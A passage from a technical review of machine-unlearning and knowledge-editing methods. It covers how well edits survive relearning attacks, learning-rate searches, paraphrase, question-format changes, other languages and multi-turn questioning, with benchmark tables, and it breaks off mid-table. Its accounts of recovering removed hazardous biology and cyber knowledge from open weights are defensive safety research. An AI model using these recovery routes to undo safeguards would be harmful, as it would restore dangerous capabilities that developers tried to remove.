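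PISCES also reverses the unwanted features, and the toy neuron suggests why that could help. Suppose an edit sets the value to −2 instead of 0 and leaves the key at (1, 0.5). The attacker's first training step on the prompt raises the value to −1.5 and also lowers the key to (0, 0.5), because when the value is negative, weaker firing raises the score. The neuron is now silent on the prompt, so further training on it cannot restore the neuron's old content. An output-side edit can thus lead the attacker to make a recognition-side edit. Real values contain many features that pull the key in different directions, so this is only a possible explanation for PISCES's results.

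The attacks also differed. The relearning text for PISCES left out the test answers, so its test was closer to disjoint relearning than MUDMAN's was. But the text came from a single Wikipedia article per concept, which gave the attacker little text to train on.

The two studies compared different things. None of the methods compared with PISCES changed only the gates, and MUDMAN's comparison did not include edits to individual features. PISCES's success is therefore evidence that precise edits last longer than broad ones, whether they change keys or values. Suslik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their tests of EMBER and SNMF, and suggest that methods that locate knowledge before editing it are inherently more resistant to relearning than fine-tuning. The athlete experiment is a reason for caution, because training random MLPs resisted relearning almost as well as training the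 lookup layers.

A better test would start from one set of neurons, edit only the keys in one copy of a model and only the values in another, and tune the relearning attack separately for each copy. Suslik and colleagues came closest to this test. They found that key edits tended to remove more knowledge than value edits, but that result doesn't show how much of the knowledge came back after relearning.

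### What happens when the attacker chooses the learning rate

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) tested ten earlier defences against relearning on WMDP's biology questions. It used five learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and recorded how many steps each model took to exceed 60% accuracy. Most of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for six of the defences and the original model.

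| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack at the lowest rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% (120 steps) | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510 steps) | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510 steps) | 66 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% (510 steps) | 50 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% (510 steps) | 46 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | Not tested | 126 |
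| None | 48.2% | 60.7% (93 steps) | 10 |

At the highest learning rate, TAR failed after 66 steps and all ten defences passed 60% within 126, though TAR looks almost unbreakable at the lowest rate. Surviving one learning rate doesn't show that a defence can survive an attack, because anyone with the weights can try another. Deeb and Roger had found the same with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. It failed once they searched more widely for good settings.

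These results don't prove that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. The original model also improved, from 48.2% to over 60%, so the attack must have taught it either some biology or how to answer this type of question. The model trained on filtered data passed 60% as well, although its developers had tried to keep hazardous biology out of its training data. It took longer than the unlearned models, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept something useful, but it was also a different base model, which may explain the difference.

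The ten defences did not include MUDMAN or PISCES, so the study does not show whether edits to selected keys or values would last longer. Because TAR's result changed with the learning rate, the results in the MUDMAN and PISCES papers should be treated as provisional until someone attacks both methods in the same way.

Rosati and colleagues also introduced SpecDef, a defence that resists relearning without removing any knowledge. It greatly increases how strongly a few weight matrices amplify certain inputs, then adds extra layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay practically the same, but its loss becomes so sharply curved that ordinary training steps overshoot. When they applied a strong version to a model already unlearned with ELM, training broke the model at all five learning rates tested.

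SpecDef illustrates why resistance to relearning does not prove erasure, since it could block retraining in the same way on a model from which nothing had been erased. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can make training fast again, with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Their proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down.

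Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, take a related approach with their method, BECON. It makes the loss on harmful data uneven in its curvature and also flat around the released weights. For a small training step of length $\rho$, the loss falls by about

$$\rho\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert$$

so a small gradient means slow progress. This extends the idea behind the silent neuron to the whole model, with gradients that are small instead of exactly zero.

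Adding BECON to NPO made Zephyr-7B much more resistant to relearning, though both attacks tested were small. After NPO alone, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 51% in three epochs of relearning, and to 63% when the attacker had 60 examples. With BECON, accuracy was still 26% after three epochs and reached 36% with 60 examples.

In separate, much longer tests, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model protected by BECON to follow harmful instructions. A classifier judged 1% of the model's responses harmful after 5 epochs, 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. By then, BECON was hardly better than TAR (55%) or RepNoise (56%). A higher learning rate had a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

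## Which edits survive paraphrase and changes of question format

People who can't retrain a model can still question it, and if an answer doesn't help, the easiest thing to try is rephrasing the question or changing its format. An edit that fails when the question changes in these ways gives little protection, even against people who can't retrain the model.

### Five ways to change a question

Suppose an unlearned model no longer completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" correctly. Someone could still ask for the same fact in other ways.

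| Variation | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Which sport is Michael Jordan known for?" | The words around the name, or the name itself |
| Fill in the blank | "Michael Jordan is a famous ___ player." | The answer completes a sentence |
| Multiple choice | The question, followed by four sports labelled A to D | The answer is a letter |
| Other tokens | A request to spell out the sport one letter at a time | The answer is the same word in different tokens |
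| Several turns | The same question after other questions, or after a message that the first answer was wrong | The text before the question |

In most of these, the model has to produce "basketball" itself, but in multiple choice it only has to select the word from the options in the prompt. This is easier because a model may recognise an answer it could not produce, or rule out the other options. Guessing also succeeds far more often, so percentage scores from the two formats are not directly comparable.

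### One set of facts in four formats

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT (Out-of-Distribution Robustness Test) to measure the effect of question format. Its targets are 200 famous people, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The benchmark pairs multiple-choice questions with fill-in-the-blank questions, and spelled-out answers with direct questions. Both formats in a pair test the same knowledge, so any difference in score between them comes from the format.

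The table shows how far each method lowered this probability in Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model. ROCR is their concept-redirection method.

| Method | Training text | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Rejection tuning | Questions and answers | −58% | −34% | −6% | −19% |
| DPO | Questions and answers | −49% | −27% | −4% | −12% |
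| Gradient ascent | Ordinary text | −42% | −49% | −20% | −15% |
| NPO | Ordinary text | −47% | −53% | −20% | −17% |
| ROCR | None | −71% | −60% | −24% | −29% |

Rejection tuning and DPO worked best on direct questions, which resemble their training data, and hardly at all on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO worked about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, but much worse when the answer was a letter or a string of characters. For example, their training had made the word "author" less likely, but not the letter B. Ye and colleagues call this dependence on the training format "form-dependent bias".

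The multiple-choice column somewhat overstates the bias, because a model with no knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. Gradient ascent removed 31% of the original margin above that level, rejection tuning 9% and ROCR 38%. Each method still did much worse on multiple choice than on the fill-in-the-blank questions.

Part of the success on direct questions came from a general reluctance to answer. Rejection tuning lowered the probability of correct answers about other people by 48% on direct questions, but by only 5% on multiple choice. The model seems to have learned to refuse a type of question more than questions about particular people. This damage is easy to miss on MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test. Rejection tuning and DPO barely affected MMLU scores but clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answers.

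ROCR had the largest effect in every format on Llama and lowered the probability of correct answers about other people by no more than 8%. On Mistral 7B, NPO had a larger effect than ROCR on fill-in-the-blank questions (−55% against −45%) and on spelled-out answers (−80% against −22%). But NPO also lowered the probability of spelled-out answers about other people by 72%, so most of its effect in that format was general damage.

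These results support breaking recognition of the subject instead of training against particular formats. But after ROCR, Llama still assigned a probability of 54% to the right letter. This may be because the answer options also contain clues. If *Carrie* is listed, the model may connect the novel to its author without recognising Stephen King's name. A variant of ROCR that redirects the name to a vector chosen to trigger refusals did best on direct questions, but its results varied more between formats, so refusal seems to depend on how the question is asked even when the subject itself is the trigger.

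### Knowing a fact and knowing how to retrieve it

Models may have to learn a question format separately from the facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained models on facts from an artificial world. When a model had seen every fact only as a statement, it gave the exact answer 0% of the time in a list format and 2.4% of the time after an unfinished sentence ending in a colon. When 5% of the facts, none of which were tested, also appeared in five other request formats, these rates rose to 38% and 72%. Adding paraphrased statements instead raised them only to 0.3% and 6%.

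A model can store a fact but be unable to produce it in a particular format, and training it on other facts in that format can teach it to do so. Unlearning on questions and answers may disrupt how the model retrieves a fact in question-and-answer format without removing the fact itself.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found this pattern in knowledge from pretraining. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims in scientific papers, then trained the model to unlearn one set and tested it on both. When they used gradient difference on computer science claims, the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the others.

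In some runs where unlearning had a stronger effect, forgetting carried over to the other set of questions, but general performance also fell. Applying NPO with a retain set to medical claims in Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy from 72% to 27% on the unlearned questions and from 56% to 15% on the others. It also lowered the MMLU score from 65% to 47%.

### A subject's key changes with the wording

ROCR and the knowledge editors avoid depending on a training format by identifying a subject from its key (here, its vector of coefficients). This works only if the key stays roughly the same however someone refers to the subject. Yan, Wang and colleagues examined whether it does in *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024).

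They start from the overlap in ROME's formula between an input's key $k$ and the edited key $k_*$, written here as $\beta(k)$. Suppose the edit raises the new answer's score by $s$, relative to the old answer, on the original prompt. In simplified form, their result is that a reliable edit needs

$$\beta(k)\,s > \varepsilon_{\text{same}} \ \text{ for every key of the subject}, \qquad |\beta(k)|\,s < \varepsilon_{\text{other}} \ \text{ for every other key}$$

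Here $\varepsilon_{\text{same}}$ is the gap the new answer has to overcome, and $\varepsilon_{\text{other}}$ is how far another subject's correct answer leads the new one. The proof assumes that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer, which is a large simplification.

Suppose both gaps are 3 and $s$ is 10. A rewording with an overlap of 0.4 adds 4 points to the new answer, which is enough, but one with an overlap of 0.2 adds only 2, so the model still gives the old answer. Doubling the edit's strength raises those 2 points to 4, but it also adds 4 points to the wrong answer for any other subject with an overlap of 0.2, so the model then answers incorrectly about that subject. No strength works unless rewordings overlap with the edited key more than other subjects do.

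Yan and colleagues measured the overlap in LLaMA 2 for 100 facts from CounterFact. Rephrasing a subject (for example, as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia") or shuffling the tokens of its name generally reduced the overlap from 1 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

The researchers then searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for other subjects with similar keys. The closest match for Michael Jordan was the word "Kobe" in a passage about career assists. This shows that unrelated keys can be far more similar than chance would predict. It doesn't show how much an edit to Jordan would affect Kobe Bryant. These similarities are also reported on a different scale from those for the rewordings, and a search through so much text is bound to find extreme cases.

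The edits failed roughly as the measurements would suggest. ROME made the new answer the most likely one for 100% of facts on the original prompt, 64% on paraphrased prompts, 63% with a rephrased subject and 14% with a shuffled one. (Paraphrases did much better in Meng and colleagues' tests, which only required the new answer to be more likely than the old one.)

### A separate path for keys

The remedy that Yan and colleagues propose is the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), a small trained module placed just before the down-projection:

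$$\hat{k} = g(k)\,p(k) + k$$

The projection $p$ moves different versions of a subject's key towards $k_*$. The gate $g$ controls whether this change is applied to each token, so that other keys stay unchanged. Training uses rephrasings of the subject in various contexts but does not include the new fact.

With REP, ROME's success on rephrased subjects rose from 61% to 88% for rephrasings used in training, but only from 63% to 76% for new ones. Success on paraphrased prompts rose from 64% to 67%. The share of related facts that stayed intact fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. REP therefore learns something general about a subject's keys, but its gain on new rephrasings is about half its gain on those used in training.

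Yan and colleagues tested REP by inserting one fact at a time, not by deleting knowledge. REP is also a separate module, so anyone with the weights of an openly released model can remove it. The original edit would remain, but it would again fail on the rewordings that REP had covered.

### The problem affects both kinds of edit

ROME rewrites a value, but a rewording whose key overlaps little with the edited key receives little of the change. Yan and colleagues also point out that such an edit adds a new output to counter the old one instead of replacing it, so the old content remains available to any input that receives too little of the edit.

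A narrow key edit can also miss paraphrases, as with the toy neuron, and a wider one affects more unrelated inputs. Key edits and value edits both target a fact through the activations that retrieve it, and those activations change with the wording.

ROCR also depends on a key, and its results on ORT may make it look better than it is. ORT's examples all refer to the person by name, so they test changes of format more than changes of name.

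An edit that changes a value in the same way for all inputs, as PISCES does, doesn't depend on matching a particular key, so it still applies when a question is reworded. However, the model may still reveal the knowledge when the question format changes. In EMBER's tests, a model edited with PISCES still answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions about removed concepts. Other weights may hold enough of the fact for the model to select it from the options.

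### Losses on outputs and losses on internal vectors

The part of the model that a training loss targets also affects which question formats the edit covers. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, first tried losses on the final word scores. The best of these directly lowered the score of the unwanted answer. It strongly suppressed that answer in the model's generated text, but the model could still select it in multiple-choice questions. Losses on the model's intermediate vectors stopped the model from either generating or selecting the answer.

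Sondej and Yang give no figures for this comparison, but it fits the other evidence. A loss on word scores can succeed by changing only the last steps before a particular word, and those changes may not affect a multiple-choice question, which ends in a different token. A loss on earlier vectors disrupts information that both formats need. Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup layers likewise carried over to multiple choice much better than edits to answer extraction did.

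Sondej and Yang consider selecting an answer much less harmful than producing it, because the person asking must already have the right answer on their list. But they take the failure as a warning that the loss may also fail in other ways. Accuracy at selecting answers can also overstate what a model knows. They examined 21 WMDP cyber questions on which relearning had raised accuracy, and the correct option was the longest in 52% of them.

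However, losses on internal vectors do not work reliably across languages. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained models on material such as profiles of fictitious authors in one language, made them unlearn part of it in the same language, and tested them in 173 other combinations of language and script. In the table, 100% means the correct answer is no more likely than in a model that never learned the facts.

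| Method | Same language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 75% |

RMU is the only one of the three methods with a loss on internal vectors, and its unlearning carried over worst when both the question and the answer changed language. It carried over much better when the answer stayed in the language used for unlearning. This may be partly due to the test, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and measures how likely each token is. RMU may scramble the vectors for answer tokens in the unlearning language, whatever the language of the question. Gradient difference did best, but its score of 111% means it made answers less likely than they would be in a model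 that had never learned them.

An edit may not survive even a change of script. In one example, researchers made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in Roman letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 54% to under 0.1% for a question in Roman letters, but only from 98% to 96% for the same question in the usual Hindi script.

Sondej and Yang saw a similar limit when they compared the weight changes that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" in different languages. The change for English was 54% similar to the one for German, 16% to the one for Russian and only 4% to the one for Portuguese. Their model had 1 billion parameters, and larger models may share more between languages, as Anthropic's findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest.

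### When the text before the question mentions the old answer

An edit can also fail on the original question if other text comes first. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed text that mentions the old answer, such as a Wikipedia summary about it, before the prompt. With the summary added, Llama 3 8B gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME, 53% after MEMIT and 73% after AlphaEdit, although all three edits had worked every time on the plain prompt. The researchers built the test from cases that had already shown the problem, so these rates do not estimate how often edits fail in general.

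The edit still held at the subject's name. The new answer ranked above the old one in the earlier layers, though the added text weakened it. Certain attention heads wrote the old answer to the final position in later layers. Switching off the most active of these heads after a ROME edit reduced the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%.

This fits the evidence that attention layers store some facts, which edits to the MLP layers would miss. But attention heads also copy words from the prompt, and here the prompt contains the old answer. A model never trained on the fact might also give that answer, so the test needs such a model as a baseline to show how much of the tendency to give the old answer comes from stored knowledge.

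### Several turns of conversation

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B questions from WMDP in conversations that did not reveal the answer. If the first answer was wrong, they told the model so and took its next choice from the other three options, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. In a separate test, they only asked the model to reconsider. The table gives Llama's accuracy on the biology questions.

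| Model | First answer | Second choice after an error | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 48.9% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 67.5% | 41.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 60.3% | 47.8% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

After gradient ascent or NPO, the model's first choices showed no sign of the knowledge, but its second choices, made among the remaining options, were right about twice as often as chance. Much of the knowledge must therefore have survived. (The original model's second choices were less accurate because they cover only questions that were hard for it.) The pattern on the cyber questions was similar but weaker, with second choices right 52% of the time after gradient ascent, 41% after NPO and 35% after RMU.

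However, gradient ascent and NPO had also reduced Llama's MMLU score from 57% to between 25% and 30%. A model that gives the same letter to every question would score about 25%, and ruling out that letter would reveal whatever it still knew about the other options. These two methods may have damaged the model's ability to choose a letter more than its knowledge of biology, and gentler versions of them might behave differently.

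RMU held up much better. When told its answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it in only 18% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the original model. Pan and Wang suggest that this robustness may be rigidity instead of deeper erasure. But rigidity can't explain why the accuracy of the model's second choices was close to guessing, because the test excluded the first answer. The model's scores for the other options therefore contained little usable information. Experiments that cancelled RMU's added vector indicate that the knowledge may still be in the weights, but these prompts did not bring it out.

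Pan and Wang also had the models answer five other questions, with feedback, before the test question. With Llama, this raised biology accuracy by a few points for most versions of gradient ascent and NPO, even when the earlier questions were about sociology. With Zephyr, the format of the earlier questions mattered more than their subject. For one version of NPO, accuracy rose from 25% to 35% after multiple-choice questions about biology, but stayed at 25% after the same questions without options.

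Again, little hazardous knowledge resurfaced after RMU, but earlier questions about biology severely reduced Llama's MMLU score. It was 55% without any earlier questions, 61% after questions about sociology and 23% after questions about biology. Attention can carry RMU's noise forward to every later question in the conversation.

All these tests use a few fixed variations, but an attacker can keep trying new ones. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) found in *REBEL* that an automated prompt search recovered more of the supposedly forgotten answers than plain questions did for every unlearning method they tested.

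## Collateral damage and edits that avoid shared representations

An edit should affect every rewording of a question but no other questions. In ROME, the overlap between keys determines how far an edit spreads. A similar overlap determines how much a training step on one fact disturbs others, which suggests a way to reduce the damage.

### The two sides of a weight update

A weight matrix $W$ in an MLP layer takes an input vector $a$, called its activation, and produces the output $Wa$. During training, each token also gives a gradient $g$, which describes how the loss would respond to a change in that output. The training step for the token is

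$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g a^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix $ga^{\top}$ is an outer product, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i a_j$. The activation represents what the model recognised in the input, and the gradient represents what should change in response.

Now suppose that a prompt about another fact sends the vector $a'$ into the same matrix, and that $g'$ is the gradient for unlearning this other fact. The step changes the matrix's output for this prompt by $-\eta\,(a \cdot a')\,g$. If the step is small, it changes the other fact's unlearning loss by about

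$$-\eta\,(a \cdot a')(g \cdot g')$$

A lower unlearning loss means that the model has lost more of the targeted fact. Unlearning that fact can also damage another one, and the damage depends on the product of two overlaps, one between the facts' activations and one between their gradients. If either overlap is zero, the other fact is unaffected. A method can therefore limit the damage by filtering the shared content out of the activations, the gradients or both.

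Key weights and value weights each have both of these sides. In the gate and up-projection, which hold the key weights, $a$ comes from the residual stream and $g$ describes how the input to each neuron should change. In the down-projection, which holds the value weights, $a$ is the list of coefficients and $g$ describes how the layer's output should change. Filtering $a$ limits which inputs the edit affects, and filtering $g$ limits how it affects them.

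### Why forgetting Paris also affects Madrid

Sondej and Yang measured this overlap in Llama 3.2 1B. They calculated the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two were 84% similar. Unlearning France's capital would therefore weaken Spain's 84% as strongly, at least for a small step and gradients of about equal size. (The researchers only compared gradients here and did not train the model.)

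The sentence about Spain was more similar to the original than the original's German translation was (54%). Facts with a different form, such as "Salt contains sodium", had a similarity of about 10%.

"Paris" could become less likely because the model loses the link between France and Paris, but also because it loses the meaning of "capital" or stops predicting an answer after "is". Most of what the model represents at that point is common to both prompts. Their activations were very similar, and their gradients somewhat less so.

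One remedy is to block changes to individual weights that other facts depend on, as MUDMAN does. Sondej and Yang tried this on the France example, using the capital of Italy to identify the harmful changes and the capital of Spain to test the result. Much of the damage to Spain remained because the individual weights differed between the two countries. But the damage formed stripes along whole rows and columns of the matrix, as expected from an outer product, where each column corresponds to one element of the activation and each row to one element of the gradient. Blocking whole rows and columns reduced the damage to Spain from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the French fact. This demonstration covered only part of one matrix, but it led to a more general method.

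### Removing the common directions

Sondej and Yang's method is called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). It assumes that whatever many training texts have in common is irrelevant to any particular fact. To find this common content, it uses principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model without changing it. For each MLP matrix, save the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output.
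2. Calculate the mean and the principal components of the activations, then do the same for the gradients.
3. Run the forget set again. Remove from each activation its part along the mean and the first 24 components, and from each gradient its part along the mean and the first 36.
4. Multiply the filtered vectors to get the weight change, scale it to a fixed size and apply it.
5. Recalculate the components after each pass, because they drift as the model changes. Training on a retain set between updates is optional.

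If $P_a$ and $P_g$ stand for the two filters, the update becomes

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t (P_g g_t)(P_a a_t)^{\top}$$

To see what the activation filter does, suppose the first number in each activation measures how much the prompt looks like a standard question about a capital, the second represents France and the third Spain. The table shows how much unlearning the French fact affects each prompt, relative to its effect on the original prompt.

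| Prompt | Activation | Effect without the filter | Effect with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, original wording | (3, 1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| France, reworded | (2, 1, 0) | 70% | 100% |
| Spain, original wording | (3, 0, 1) | 90% | 0% |

Without the filter, the edit affects Spain more than it affects the reworded question about France. Removing the first number leaves (0, 1, 0), which doesn't overlap with Spain and overlaps equally with both questions about France. The filter also removes most of the signal, so the filtered step has to be ten times as large to have the same effect on the original prompt. The filter works only if part of the activation is specific to France.

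To find the best number of components to remove, Sondej and Yang measured accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions after relearning. Any number from 12 to 48 on either side worked about equally well. Removing the first few activation components was crucial, and removing only the mean worked poorly.

They also introduced a new loss, MLP breaking, which trains each MLP layer so that its output on hazardous text no longer resembles its original output. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, does this to the residual stream instead. When they applied Circuit Breakers to layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the cyber questions after relearning was 57.2%. Adding CIR's filters reduced it to 43.7%, and switching to the new loss reduced it further to 37.4%. In this comparison, the filters lowered accuracy about twice as much as the new loss did.

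### What CIR achieved on WMDP

The main tests used disjoint relearning on Llama 3.1 8B. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the rival methods a rise of up to 3%. CIR still reduced post-relearning accuracy by 80 times as much as the best rival on biology and 30 times as much on cyber.

Such ratios are due more to the rivals' weak effects than to the strength of CIR. Accuracy on the biology questions started at about 64% and could fall by only about 39 points before reaching chance, so an 80-fold advantage means the best rival's lasting effect was about half a point or less.

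*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from another group, applied CIR with the MLP-breaking loss to the same model and the same selection of questions. Biology accuracy fell from 64.0% to 22.1% and rose to 29.7% after relearning. Cyber accuracy fell from 57.6% to 20.2% and rose to 37.2%. MMLU hardly changed (65.1% before, and 64.8% and 65.0% after). Relearning therefore restored about 18% of the lost accuracy on biology and about 45% on cyber.

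These tests are small, each covering about a fifth of the selected questions (around 29 in biology and 41 in cyber). The researchers also unlearned each tested fact individually, using three short sentences written for each question. Removing a whole field would take far more such sentences, and Sondej and Yang note that publishing them would be a security risk.

### Does any damage make unlearning reversible?

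Sondej and Yang make the stronger claim that unlearning achieved by disrupting general representations is easy to reverse. They split each of 50 unlearning runs on the cyber questions at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Relearning could undo progress made after that point but not progress made before it. They argue that damage to general representations is easy to repair because an attacker's training data also uses those representations.

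The 0.1% threshold is less certain than the explanation. The researchers found it by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held across 50 runs. All of these runs used versions of CIR on one model and one dataset.

Later results suggest that unlearning can last without keeping disruption below 0.1%, though disruption may still be a useful warning sign. Xiao and colleagues combined RMU with CIR and their own additional filter to unlearn the years of historical events. This raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10%, but relearning raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 33.7%. The successor to CIR also became more resistant when its developers allowed more disruption.

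### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) developed that successor in *RepSelect*. They first compared where unlearning and relearning change the weights. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found the directions in which activations vary most on hazardous biology text. They then measured what share of each weight change within the analysed directions fell in the top 50.

The top 50 directions accounted for 34% of the change made by a simulated relearning attack, 33–41% of the change made by existing unlearning methods, and about 6% of the change made by RepSelect. A change spread evenly over 400 directions would put 12.5% in the top 50. The contrast was larger in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, where the share was 50–62% for the attack and the existing methods and about 4% for RepSelect. On this account, relearning easily reverses ordinary unlearning because both mainly change the same directions.

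RepSelect's low share mostly confirms that the method does what it was designed to do. A separate experiment is better evidence that the location matters. The researchers restricted the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the weaker bands generally unlearned more within the same limit on damage, and relearning recovered less.

The method replaces CIR's repeated updates with a single one:

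1. Train a small add-on to the weights for one pass over the forget set, so that the model displays the unwanted knowledge or behaviour as strongly as possible.
2. With the add-on active, calculate the unlearning gradient for the whole forget set and add it up into one matrix $G$ for each MLP matrix.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the strongest 512 parts of $G$. Each has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\lambda_i$.
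4. Weaken these parts instead of deleting them, by multiplying the component along $v_i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. Do the same along $u_i$.
5. Discard the add-on and apply the filtered matrix to the original weights in one step.

If a part is ten times as strong as the weakest one, each filter keeps a tenth of it, and the two together keep 1%. The strongest parts of the original gradient therefore contribute least to the update.

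Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and five datasets. The datasets covered hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about famous people, and two unwanted tendencies (flattering users and encouraging cruelty to animals). The researchers held every method to the same small limit on changes to the model's predictions for Wikipedia text. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did, measured after disjoint relearning.

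The table gives the average probability per token of the correct answer to WMDP's biology questions in Llama.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After training on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After training on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| After rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

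NPO had unlearned almost nothing before the attack because the limit on disruption constrained it tightly. The comparison therefore mainly shows that RepSelect can remove much more without causing noticeable damage. RepSelect still did better when the researchers allowed 30 times as much disruption. Its score after relearning fell to 0.5%, while every rival stayed above 11%. However, it also reduced MMLU from 71% to 49%, so the strongest version is not usable.

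The gap was smaller when the model had to write its own answers. After the most successful stage of relearning, the original model's answers contained 28.3% of the reference words, compared with 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect. The comparison also left out CIR, so these results don't show how much RepSelect, its successor, improves on it.

### Which side of the update matters more?

RepSelect's developers also compared filtering only the activations, only the gradients, and both. This is the closest available measurement of how much each side contributes, but one version of the test can't separate them. When the directions come from the forget set, $G$ consists of matched pairs of input and output directions:

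$$G = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Halving the component along $v_i$ has the same effect on $G$ as halving the component along $u_i$. The two one-sided filters are therefore identical, so their equal results can't show which side matters.

Filtering activations and filtering gradients had different effects when the directions came from the retain set. Filtering only the activations consistently beat unfiltered unlearning, but filtering only the gradients barely helped and was the only filter that did not consistently do so. In a stronger version that divided by the squares of the strengths, filtering both beat filtering either alone in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

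Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the edit respond to fewer inputs, and restricting what it changes helps further. This fits the France example, where the activations overlapped more than the gradients did, and CIR's dependence on removing the first few activation components.

The result means that a change to key or value weights does less damage when the change depends on something specific in the input. It doesn't mean that editing key weights is better than editing value weights, because RepSelect applies both filters to all three MLP matrices.

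There is also a theoretical reason to filter both sides. Sondej and colleagues derive the update that unlearns most for a given effect on the retain set, using a standard approximation:

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\, G\, \Sigma_a^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how much the activations and gradients vary in each direction on the retain set. Dividing by them weakens changes in the directions that other knowledge uses most. ROME does this for activations by multiplying the subject's key by $C^{-1}$.

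Sondej and colleagues describe the strongest directions as shared and the weaker ones, misleadingly, as specific to hazardous text. The top ten directions contained 19.3% of the variation on hazardous biology text and 4.5% of the variation on the retain set, a ratio of 4.3. The ratio was only 1.4 for the weakest directions measured, so by this measure the strongest directions are the most specific to hazardous text. The formula helps explain why there is still reason to avoid them. Changing a strong direction does more collateral damage because it carries much more of the retain set's variation than a weak one does.

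### Why relearning restores some directions faster

Xiao and colleagues studied the same pattern in the outputs of MLP layers. They call the directions with the most variation dominant components and the rest minor components. Unlearning mostly moved the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement in minor components.

They explain this with a simplified model of training, in which the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

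$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $cT$ is 1. A component with a variance of 3 then recovers by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.03 by only 3%. Training for 100 times as long would bring the minor component to 95% too, so this argument only shows that recovery is slow. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components mostly represent details of individual texts. Training on other facts would then push them in inconsistent directions that cancel out, however long it lasts.

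Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, while CIR filters the weight change afterwards. The table compares the two methods, using the MLP-breaking loss in every row. Each arrow goes from accuracy after unlearning to accuracy after relearning.

| Method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU after unlearning biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 58.7% |
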